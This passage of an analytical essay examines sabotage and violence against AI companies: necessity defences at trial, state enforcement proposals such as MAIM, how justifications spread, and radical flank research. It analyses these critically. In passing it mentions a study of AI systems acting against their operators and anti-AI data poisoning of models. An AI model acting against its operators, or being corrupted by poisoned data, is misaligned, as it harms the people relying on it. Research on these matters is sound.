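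In Schoon, the court held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not itself the object of the protest. It reasoned that a lawful government policy does not count as a legal harm, that a protest in a tax office would not stop the war the protesters opposed, and that people can always petition Congress. Schoon does not bind California's state courts, and part of its reasoning concerns government policy, while OpenAI is a private company. But its points about causation and alternatives apply equally to protesters who chain OpenAI's doors, because they do not object to the trespass law they are breaking.

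The pipeline "valve turners" had a better argument about causation. On 11 October 2016, five climate activists shut off pipelines carrying Canadian tar-sands oil into Washington, Montana, North Dakota and Minnesota. They warned the operators by telephone and waited for the police. The oil stopped for a few hours, although the companies could pump it later.

At their trials in Montana and North Dakota, judges refused to allow the necessity defence, and juries convicted the defendants. In Washington, Ken Ward's first jury could not reach a verdict, and a second convicted him of burglary. An appeals court overturned that conviction in 2019, ruling that the jury should have heard his necessity defence. That precedent lasted until 2021, when the state's Supreme Court ruled, in the case of a minister who had blocked coal and oil trains, that people always have reasonable legal alternatives to disobeying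 constitutional laws.

The Minnesota judge allowed the necessity defence but acquitted the defendants before they could present it, because the prosecution had not proved that they damaged the pipeline. The case is therefore poor evidence that a court would excuse shutting down a pipeline or a data centre to prevent a greater harm.

### The Stop AI trial

From the beginning, Stop AI planned to argue necessity. In a notice for a January 2025 trial date, it said that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were justified in blocking OpenAI's entrance and a nearby road in autumn 2024 "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". The case that reached a jury concerned a later blockade, on 22 February 2025.

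Transformer reported that someone from the public defender's office went on stage at an event with Sam Altman in the autumn of 2025 and served him with a subpoena. The defence wanted him to testify about the dangers of AI, but a judge quashed the subpoena in December. Altman had once described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us". Wynd Kaufmyn, the member of Stop AI who stood trial in 2026, cited the remark as one of her reasons for joining the blockade. Altman's testimony might have helped to show that the fear was sincere and reasonable, but it could not have shown that a blockade would reduce the danger.

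On the morning her trial was due to begin, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue a necessity defence and hoped to subpoena Altman again. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed that defence and less if he did not. She faced up to a year in jail and said she was "willing to accept the consequences".

The jury convicted her on four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Kaufmyn said the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans". Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence and the prosecutors' announcement do not mention whether Judge Michael Begert let the jury consider necessity, so the verdict may not mean that the jury rejected it. Stuart Russell testified for the defence, which suggests that jurors heard something about the danger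 of AI, but he could have been supporting an argument other than necessity, such as one about her intent.

Begert dismissed the count against Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, a decision Mishaan attributed to "first amendment issues", meaning the constitutional protection of speech. Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, which credits reduced to seven. The jail term was due to begin on 14 August. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could pay off her fines with 128 hours of community service.

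Hsiung's appeal may be more useful to Stop AI than anything in this verdict. The appeals court reversed his convictions for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, because both crimes require specific intent and the jury should have heard that he honestly, if mistakenly, believed necessity made his conduct lawful. Kaufmyn was convicted under the same section on trespass with intent. A future defendant who had taken legal advice before a blockade might be able to argue an honest mistake even if the judge rules out a necessity defense. That argument would not help against every charge, since the court upheld Hsiung's conviction for refusing to leave.

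After Kaufmyn's conviction, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* that the jury had rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) reports that the physicist Max Tegmark called the trial farcical. He objected that a 69-year-old woman was going to jail for nonviolent protest while AI executives who warn that their own products may cause human extinction were not. His complaint is about which acts the law forbids, and although the jury could have acquitted Kaufmyn, only a legislature could outlaw what the executives are doing.

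### Yudkowsky's call for state enforcement

In a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the largest computing clusters, track sales of advanced chips, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

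In the article's most controversial part, on enforcement, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a forbidden cluster. He wanted them to fear a violation of the moratorium more than a shooting war between nations. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

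Supporters see governments' use of force to enforce a moratorium as ordinary law enforcement on an international scale. They argue that every law ultimately relies on force, and that a rule against a technology that could kill everyone is an unusually good reason to use it. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put diplomacy and an explicit warning before any attack. Governments could enforce most of a moratorium through inspections, chip controls and prosecutions, without attacking anyone.

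The comparison with law enforcement is weakest when the target is a country that never joined the treaty, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, which any permanent member can veto. International law has its own necessity plea, but under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state must be protecting an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and its act must be the only way to do so. Even then, the plea cannot excuse aggression. A government that bombs a data centre because of a disputed forecast would therefore face much the same objections as Hsiung.

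Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is the nearest precedent. Israel said it was acting in self-defence because Iraq might use the reactor to make a bomb. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that it prompted Iraq to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. Iraq never got a bomb, and people still disagree about how much the strike contributed to that. Even so, a state can misjudge whether an attack will reduce the danger, as a private saboteur can.

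### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on rivalry between states rather than a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other country, while one that lost control of it could endanger them all, so rivals have good reason to sabotage any project that comes close to building it. Rivals might begin with espionage and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

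A government that expects this response should see little point in racing for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think this standoff already exists between the great powers, and they want to make it more stable. Governments would explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, allow some inspection, and keep large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

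Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, criticised the nuclear comparison soon afterwards. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate against a country that has launched an attack. Carrying out a MAIM threat would look more like preventive war, because the target would have attacked nobody. The target might retaliate, particularly if the data centre also served its armed forces or much of its economy.

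The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised a second problem: governments may not be able to tell how advanced a rival's project is. Satellite images can show a large building but not a better algorithm. A government could miss a dangerous breakthrough or attack a harmless project. If three rivals each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking the same harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27%. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to military attacks. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfect information. This is a fair point about deterring a cautious government, but it does not make mistaken attacks any less likely.

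### Does public authority make the difference?

Public authority matters most inside a country. Yudkowsky's point about predictable force applies there, since a company can avoid force by obeying a ban on training runs above a certain size. It can also challenge the ban in court, but it has no way to appeal an arsonist's decision. Officials who exceed their powers can also lose a lawsuit or an election.

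Open protesters are in between. Kaufmyn used her own name and accepted her punishment, and the valve turners also gave warning. This made them more accountable than the cells that burned cables in Berlin, and arguably more so than an intelligence agency that secretly damages a foreign laboratory. But they still decided for themselves which lawful business to stop, and accepting punishment does not give the people affected a say in that decision.

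A strike authorised by the Security Council under a widely accepted treaty would have much of the authority that supporters claim. A strike by a few treaty members on a country that had refused to join would have less, because the target never accepted the rule and could not vote the attackers out. An attack under MAIM would have the least, because each government judges its rivals' projects for itself and the proposal's covert sabotage works partly by concealing who is responsible. A general threat issued in advance gives some warning, but a company or country cannot reliably avoid an attack unless it knows what will trigger one.

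States have a better excuse than individuals in one respect. Lord Hoffmann objected to private force because citizens have courts and elections to settle their disputes. Governments have no world legislature to petition and often no court that can compel a rival to appear. They can negotiate, inspect and impose sanctions, but if all of that failed, a government could more credibly claim to have run out of alternatives than a protester in San Francisco could. It could also do far more harm by acting on a mistaken forecast. Public authority helps to settle who may decide, but it does not show that a particular attack is proportionate or would work.

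None of this applies to a private person who agrees with Yudkowsky. No moratorium treaty exists, so nobody can claim to be enforcing one. Wanting a law that lets police close a laboratory doesn't give someone the right to burn it down, just as supporting higher taxes doesn't give someone the right to empty a neighbour's bank account.

Some readers miss this distinction or do not believe it will hold. When the sentence about airstrikes is quoted on its own, readers can't see that it was addressed to governments. The TIME article emphasised the stakes and did not tell private readers to refrain from violence, which Yudkowsky may have thought too obvious to mention. Émile Torres, a critic of the AI safety movement and a supporter of Stop AI, warned in 2025 that people in that movement might start to talk about "the use of force, military strikes, or targeted killings". Transformer reports that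 Torres mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. Torres's list does not separate military strikes, which a government might order, from targeted killings, which a private person might attempt.

Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, treated private violence as unacceptable that same year. It hired the podcast host John Sherman as its director of public engagement, then quickly parted ways with him when it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risks. Hendrycks, the organisation's director, had just published a strategy in which governments threaten to bomb data centres. The two positions are compatible, but they look hypocritical without an argument about authority, which a short quotation leaves out. Yudkowsky made that argument at length in his 2026 essay, three years after the article and only after someone had thrown a firebomb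 at Altman's home.

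## How do justifications of sabotage spread?

People who come to see sabotage as a lesser evil can find that argument ready-made in anarchists' statements after attacks, the writings of Theodore Kaczynski, the online celebration of Luigi Mangione, and even taunts from people who want AI developed faster. Very few people who encounter the argument act on it, so it is hard to tell how much it contributes to violence.

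### How a greater evil excuses a smaller one

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people who think of themselves as decent manage to do harm. Most people avoid cruelty partly because they expect to despise themselves afterwards, and Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways they switch that expectation off. One way is "advantageous comparison", which means comparing a harmful act with something much worse so that the act seems minor or even kind. Bandura thought this was easiest for people who had also decided that peaceful methods were useless and that the act would prevent far more suffering than it caused. Those two judgements are almost the same as the last two premises of the lesser-evil argument for sabotage.

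Sam Kirchner, the co-founder whom Stop AI expelled, seems to have reasoned this way. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, he considered almost anything he did justifiable because he believed OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". A leaflet and a firebomb both look trivial next to the death of everything, so the comparison cannot help anyone choose between them.

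Bandura was describing how people come to accept an argument, and an argument that eases someone's conscience may still be sound. The danger is that people stop at the comparison and don't ask whether the act would work or whom else it might hurt.

In 1957, the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza noticed something similar in teenage delinquents. Many delinquents admired honest people and felt guilty about their offences, so they had not simply rejected society's rules. Sykes and Matza argued that they had learned excuses that temporarily suspended the rules, called "techniques of neutralisation". Delinquents denied responsibility, denied that anyone was hurt, claimed that the victim deserved it, accused their accusers, or appealed to a higher loyalty. A saboteur can combine most of these excuses by saying that insurance will pay, the company deserved it, the police protect the real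 criminals, and humanity matters more than the law. The Volcano Group came close to saying that its victims deserved it when it said it had deliberately blacked out wealthy districts of Berlin.

Sykes and Matza thought the excuse came first and made the offence possible. But people also make up excuses afterwards, so a statement published after a fire cannot show which came first. In 1994, Robert Agnew found some support for the original theory in a survey that questioned the same American teenagers more than once. Those who accepted more excuses for violence were more likely to be violent later. Political arson is very different from teenage fights, so the finding may not apply to it.

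### Attackers with an audience

Anarchist cells usually publish a statement after an attack, explaining why the target deserved it and often urging readers to carry out attacks of their own. The Informal Anarchist Federation organised itself around such statements. When it announced itself in Italy in 2003, it had no membership, and anyone who accepted a few principles could carry out an attack and sign it with the federation's name. Groups as far away as Chile and Indonesia later did so. The Italians who shot a nuclear executive in 2012 named their cell after a jailed Greek anarchist, whose group praised them for striking a "high priest of the new totalitarianism of science and technology".

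These exchanges show that attackers read one another's statements and wanted to belong to something larger. But most of the people who signed were probably committed anarchists already, so the exchanges do not show that a statement ever persuaded a peaceful reader to commit arson.

Kaczynski wrote that he had killed people to give his message some chance of making a lasting impression. His manifesto, which The Washington Post printed in 1995, contains a clear example of advantageous comparison. He admitted that the collapse of industrial society would cause great suffering, but argued that it should come soon because a later collapse would be worse. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* describes him as an inspiration to many anti-technology extremists and identifies the same fear of a coming disaster in recent violence over AI.

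The man Italian police arrested in April 2026 over alleged plans inspired by Kaczynski had more than 200,000 Instagram followers. Kaczynski's ideas can evidently reach a large audience on an ordinary social network. But people follow accounts for many reasons, so the follower count doesn't measure how many agreed with him, let alone how many would hurt anyone.

Mangione's case had nothing to do with AI. Prosecutors accuse him of murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. Admirers raised money for his defence, sold goods with his face on them and portrayed him as an avenger of patients. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) cites an Emerson College poll in which 41 per cent of respondents aged 18 to 29 called the killing at least somewhat acceptable. Young people are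 a small subgroup in a national poll, and respondents risk little by telling a pollster they approve of a killing. The question was also about the killing of a health insurance executive, so the answers do not show how young people view attacks on AI companies.

Even so, the celebration may have led other attackers to expect public sympathy. Federal prosecutors accuse a California warehouse worker of burning down his workplace in April 2026 in a dispute about wages. They say that in a phone call he compared his act to Thompson's killing and predicted that "a lot of people are going to understand".

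The Soufan Center found a "limited but notable" number of messages supporting that month's attack on Sam Altman's home, far fewer than after Thompson's death. Mowshowitz was most alarmed by an Instagram comment section where people with no evident interest in extinction risk cheered the attacker on.

### "Why don't you go bomb a data center?"

Some of the bluntest statements of the lesser-evil argument come from people who do not believe its first premise. In one of the posts that Mowshowitz collected, the poster asks Holly Elmore why she doesn't "go bomb a data center" if stopping AI is so important. In another, the poster tells the writer Andy Masley that if AI leaders really were likely to cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified".

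Even if most people who post such things only want to mock, they are telling frightened people that violence follows from their beliefs and would prove those beliefs sincere. An observer Mowshowitz quotes thinks some of this is deliberate, a bad-faith attempt to "elicit a desirable mistake". A reader who already feels ashamed of doing nothing could take the taunt literally.

Nobody has shown that the man accused of attacking Altman's home read any of these posts. His alleged wish to prove himself "fully sincere" resembles the demand in them, but people were using violence to prove their sincerity long before the debate about AI began.

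### What the accused man wrote

Daniel Moreno-Gama, who has pleaded not guilty, published some of his reasoning before his arrest. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) reports that he called himself a "curious internet nerd" and had once thought ChatGPT was "awesome". On PauseAI's public Discord server he went by "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, according to The Decoder (2026). In early December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He did not say what kind of action he meant. A moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

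Between January and March 2026 he published six long posts on Substack. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he argued that advanced civilisations have often met weaker ones with conquest and genocide, and that humanity was about to put itself in the weaker position because "a few insecure men at the top" had decided it should. He asked whether everyone else should just let it happen. He then praised the Martyr, who dies for ideas, and the Warrior, who is also willing to kill for them "because he believes the world will benefit". He told readers to follow their spirit on behalf of people who could not defend themselves.

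The essay combines several of the excuses that Bandura, Sykes and Matza described. It presents killing as minor compared with extinction, the culprits as few and contemptible, the Warrior as acting for the defenceless, and persuasion as pointless because others have already made the choice. The passages that The Decoder quotes don't explain how killing anyone would stop AI.

Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that the suspect told the producers of a podcast months before the attack that he had considered "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs". In a recorded interview, however, he said he understood the frustration of anyone who might advocate that, "but it's not practical. It's not worth it." At least in that remark, his objection was that killing would not work. Someone with no other objection may drop it if he becomes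 desperate enough, so there is a practical reason to insist that violence is wrong as well as useless.

Earlier in 2026 he had also joined Stop AI's online forum. According to the group, as quoted in Fortune (2026), he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he got a firm yes and never posted there again. He may have wanted to recruit someone, to debate whether violence was ever right, or only to learn the rules. The answer kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also meant that nobody there found out what he was thinking or tried to talk him out of it.

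The document that police say they found on him borrowed from mainstream AI research in its account of the danger. RealClearMarkets notes that he used the term "agentic misalignment", the title of a 2025 Anthropic study of AI systems that act against their operators.

But his lawyer, Diamond Ward, told the Associated Press that he was "a kind, hard-working person" who had publicly advocated peaceful measures, and that he acted in a mental health crisis without any desire to harm. His remark that killing was "not practical" gives her account some support. If he did throw the firebomb, illness might explain why he acted when many others with the same fear did not, and the public argument about AI might explain why he targeted Altman.

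The Soufan Center sees a progression in his posts from interest in AI safety to fear of extinction and then to endorsement of martyrdom. The order is plausible, but it is much easier to see in hindsight. Other people have presumably written equally bleak essays and gone no further, and nobody studies their old posts for warning signs.

### The accountability gap

Comparing harm with extinction can persuade someone that the harm is permissible, but it doesn't settle whom to harm. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, has a theory about how people angry at AI choose their targets. He describes an "accountability gap" in which AI systems spread decisions across so many designers, managers and customers that someone can suffer serious harm although no identifiable person decided to cause it. For example, a worker may lose her job to software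 although no executive singled her out, or an algorithm may reject a man's benefits claim because of design choices made months earlier by engineers who knew nothing about him.

People in this position often have nobody to appeal to, and Veilleux-Lepage expects some of them to turn on whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a councillor or a data centre. He also expects attackers to move to easier targets as executives hire more guards. The Soufan Center sees this shift already in threats over local data-centre decisions, but residents may threaten a councillor either because they cannot reach a technology executive or because the councillor voted for something they hate.

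The two attacks on American homes in April 2026 only partly fit the theory. Ron Gibson had publicly supported the data centre in his district, and Altman runs the company whose work the suspect feared. Each had made choices that an opponent could identify, so opponents had little need to look for someone to blame. The theory may work better for layoffs and automated refusals, where the harm has already happened and no one is obviously responsible.

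Veilleux-Lepage treats fear of extinction as a separate case because the harm lies entirely in the future. The important factors are then whether people believe the forecast and whether they think institutions can still act on it. He offers his framework as theory and does not test it against a dataset. He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have the kinds of grievances he describes and that only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone, so the grievances could at most be a background condition.

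### What researchers have measured online

In November 2025 the Soufan Center reported that online threats to sabotage data centres had proliferated over the previous year. The most common messages included calls to destroy the centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods. Its May 2026 report, based on manual analysis and automated collection of social media posts, still found that sabotage of data centres was the most frequent threat, and described the number of violent comments as "small but growing". The report does not give the sample size or the share of comments that were violent, so readers cannot tell whether opponents of AI were using more violent language or had simply become more numerous.

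*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026. Fifteen of the communities opposed AI, four supported it, two hosted debate, and four discussed AI in general. The researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, used those labels to choose a language model that agreed well with human judgement, and had the model classify the rest.

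About 30 per cent of posts in the communities devoted to the conflict were "toxic", compared with 4.4 per cent in general communities. The rate was 35.6 per cent in communities that supported AI and 29.1 per cent in those that opposed it, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the supporters' communities, two thirds of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI.

The number of posts grew far more than the toxic share. After data cleaning, the communities devoted to the conflict had 124 posts in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026, about 38 times as many. The toxic share rose from 24.3 per cent in 2023 to 30.3 per cent in 2024 and then stayed roughly level. The growth in posts alone would have produced many more hostile posts even if the toxic share had not changed, so a "growing number" of violent comments may be weak evidence that people became more hostile.

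Zhang and colleagues also found 3,312 posts about taking action against AI. In the communities on either side of the conflict, most of these concerned the data that companies train on. The most popular method there was to alter images slightly so that models cannot learn an artist's style from them. Only 4.6 per cent of the actions involved data poisoning, or feeding models deliberately corrupted material. In the anti-AI communities, 544 posts dealt with image alteration, data poisoning or traps for programs that collect web pages, and 30.7 per cent of those (about 167) urged people to use such tools. That is roughly one in 700 of everything those communities posted. Within a given community, people who wrote about such actions were less likely than others to post abuse.

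These figures cannot show how common support for arson is. The definition of toxicity covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments, so a calm argument for burning a building might not count as toxic. The search for actions relied mainly on the names of known tools and missed most actions that named none. The researchers also excluded posts marked as removed or deleted from the toxicity figures, and open calls for violence on a moderated site would often be among those posts.

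### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

Within days of the attack on Altman's home, people were arguing over whether warnings of extinction had caused it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary language from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* describes Lehane as dividing people into doomers and those who expect AI to bring abundance and leisure. Altman does not fit neatly into either group, since he wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

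Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and longtime critic of the AI safety movement, has argued for years that apocalyptic messages radicalise people, and she drew attention to Moreno-Gama's username. Techdirt's article on Kirchner makes the same argument. Two troubled young men who said they feared the end of the world are a reason to take the argument seriously, but critics found both cases by starting with people who had already behaved alarmingly. A researcher estimating the message's effect would also have to count the people who heard it and stayed peaceful.

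PauseAI says it provides an alternative to violence. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told CNN (in a report carried by KRDO) that the group exists to give people "a peaceful, democratic path" to act on their concerns. PauseAI has argued that without such a path, people are more likely to act alone and without support. This might be true, but Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's server about two years before the attack. If the charges against him are true, access to a peaceful group was evidently not enough to stop him.

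Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* observes that Altman and other AI chief executives have themselves spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. If warnings of extinction cause violence, they share the responsibility, and the message would remain even if activists went silent.

Mowshowitz opposes any rule against saying that AI might kill everyone, because it would stop people from warning about a technology that really did threaten humanity. But he wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", or saying that the laboratories brought violence on themselves. He notes that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has given "traitor" as another example. Mowshowitz distinguishes predictions, such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", from accusations against particular people. This distinction fits Bandura's account fairly well, since people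 find it easier to hurt someone they have come to see as wicked. But predictions and accusations can't be separated completely, because anyone who believes the prediction can work out who is building the AI.

Veilleux-Lepage argues that someone could go from reading mainstream work on AI safety to carrying out an attack without distorting anything they had read, just by adding the premise that every lawful channel is closed. "A Eulogy for Man" tells readers both that AI is dangerous and that politics is hopeless. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, the second claim may do more to lead frightened people to violence.

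Opposition to abortion is a useful comparison, which Masley uses to urge caution in how people describe particular individuals. Tens of millions of Americans believe that abortion kills a human being, and some call it mass murder. The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, has counted 11 murders, 42 bombings and about 200 arsons since 1977. These crimes are terrible, but they involve a tiny fraction of the believers, which suggests that thinking a massacre is under way does not make most people violent.

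A message can still cause violence even if very few of the people who hear it become violent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a message reaches 100 million people and raises each one's chance of attacking someone from one in ten million to two in ten million. Almost everyone who hears it stays peaceful, but it produces ten extra attackers. An effect this small would be nearly impossible to detect in a survey. People who say that extinction talk causes some violence and people who say that believers are overwhelmingly peaceful could therefore both be right. Even then, ten extra attackers would not be a good reason to suppress a warning that was true and might save many more lives.

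Some anti-abortion killers had a more specific justification than other opponents of abortion did. In 1993 Paul Hill, a former minister, circulated a statement that lethal force in defence of the unborn was justified, and about 30 people signed it. The next year he killed a doctor and the doctor's escort in Florida. Millions of people shared his view of abortion, but very few had endorsed killing over it, so publicly endorsing violence would have been a far better warning sign than opposing abortion.

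*You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that movements usually turn violent because the authorities use violence against their members, and treats the bombings of abortion clinics as an exception. The exception is relevant to AI because the bombers thought they were preventing deaths, as people who sabotage AI development might. The bombers' justification was simpler, since closing a clinic might stop some abortions, whereas closing one AI laboratory might not change the risk of extinction.

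## Does a radical wing help or harm the moderates?

A radical wing can raise or lower support for the moderates in its movement, and sociologists call either change a radical flank effect. In experiments, moderate groups have usually gained a little support or none, while the radicals have lost support almost every time. These results come mostly from climate and animal-rights campaigns. Nobody can yet tell whether the attacks of April 2026 helped or hurt the campaign against frontier AI.

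### Contrast and association

Contrast is the usual explanation for a positive flank effect. Someone who has just read about activists smashing windows may find a moderate group's petition more reasonable than they did before. A negative effect works through guilt by association, when the same reader decides that everyone in the movement is dangerous, including the petitioners.

Radicals can also draw attention to a neglected subject. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group itself said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. British energy bills also rose steeply around that time,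 which would have drawn attention to insulation anyway.

Other effects do not depend on public opinion. A government may make concessions to moderates to avoid dealing with the radicals, or it may crack down on the whole movement.

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, studied donations to seven major American civil-rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). He found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations when radical ones were active, and he saw no "white backlash" in the donations. But the timing alone cannot prove that the radicals caused the increase, since donors may have been responding to the movement's general rise. In Social Change Lab's summary, the radicals include Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference and the moderates include the older NAACP, so someone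 who cites Haines in defence of sabotage is relying partly on the effects of nonviolent marches.

### What the experiments found

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one, using two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants first read about one group in a movement, whose goals and tactics the researchers varied separately. They then read about a moderate group in the same movement, which was described identically to everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

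Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 points when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it did not. The difference is about 0.14 standard deviations, the same size as the effect in an earlier experiment on animal rights. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive only about 54 per cent of the time. The other group's goals made no significant difference to support for the moderates in either experiment.

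Participants who had read about radical tactics saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more, as the contrast explanation predicts. But in the animal-rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost 0.95 points of support, about four times what the moderates gained.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive result. Participants read about both groups within minutes, which made the contrast vivid, and no hostile politician or newspaper told them that the groups were really the same.

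Later experiments have produced less consistent results. For *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had 485 people in Britain read a made-up newspaper story about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. When one group harassed people and its demonstration injured a security guard, support for the peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher. But in a second experiment, with 455 Americans and a story about fracking, the gain was 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Support clearly rose only among people who already cared a lot about the environment.

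Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found an effect of 0.03, which is close to zero. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.4, so the result is hard to reconcile with the large British effect but easily compatible with the small one that Simpson and colleagues found. The study has not been peer reviewed, and Americans may respond differently from Britons.

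The best evidence against a positive effect comes from France. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment with 8,001 people, some of whom read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. None of the extreme protests increased support for a more moderate climate group. If the four protest groups and the control group were the same size, each had about 1,600 people, probably enough to detect an effect of 0.14.

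What the moderates say about the radicals may explain some of the disagreement. The preprint *They're going too far* reports an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults in which moderate climate activists gained from a radical wing when they openly distanced themselves from it, but not when they endorsed it. Distancing can't always be necessary, though, because the moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained without mentioning the radicals.

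### What happens to support for the cause

Support for a group can rise while support for the law it wants falls. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, reduced participants' support for the movement, and in five of the six experiments they also reduced support for its cause. These effects were largely independent of participants' prior ideology.

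Two of the same researchers worked on the 2022 experiments, in which radical tactics did not reduce support for climate policies or people's willingness to eat less meat. But the French researchers found that support for measures such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies fell, and that it fell further as the protests became more extreme.

Other researchers are more reassuring. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in Britain. Blockading and spray-painting property alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider movement or its cause. In CECE's *How Effective are Climate Protests at Swaying Policy* (2023), Dana Fisher, Oscar Berglund and Colin Davis similarly say that disruptive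 protest does not seem to reduce concern about climate change or support for climate policies. The French sample was more than ten times the size of Nylund's two combined, so Nylund's experiments could easily have missed a small loss of support. Even a small loss would matter to a campaign like PauseAI's, which needs public support mainly to get governments to pass a law.

### The motorway blockade

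In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024.

The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The more people's awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased, the more favourable they tended to become towards Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab considers this a clear positive flank effect.

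The link is statistically significant but explains only part of the rise. Each additional point of awareness was associated with 0.09 more points of support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so if both figures use the survey's scales, greater awareness accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. Much of the rest could have come from COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which began during the survey period. Social Change Lab replies that the summit cannot explain why awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies.

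That reply also shows the campaign's main disappointment, which was that support for climate policies rose, but not because people had heard more about Just Stop Oil. If anything, those whose awareness grew most became slightly less supportive, although this could easily be chance. There were also weak signs that the protests polarised opinion by putting off people who already had little sympathy for Friends of the Earth.

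An earlier Social Change Lab poll found no such hint of a loss after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022. The researchers suggest this was because the depot protests involved more people and inconvenienced the public less. If they are right, barricading an AI company's office should risk a smaller loss than blocking a motorway.

### Armed groups, riots and sabotage

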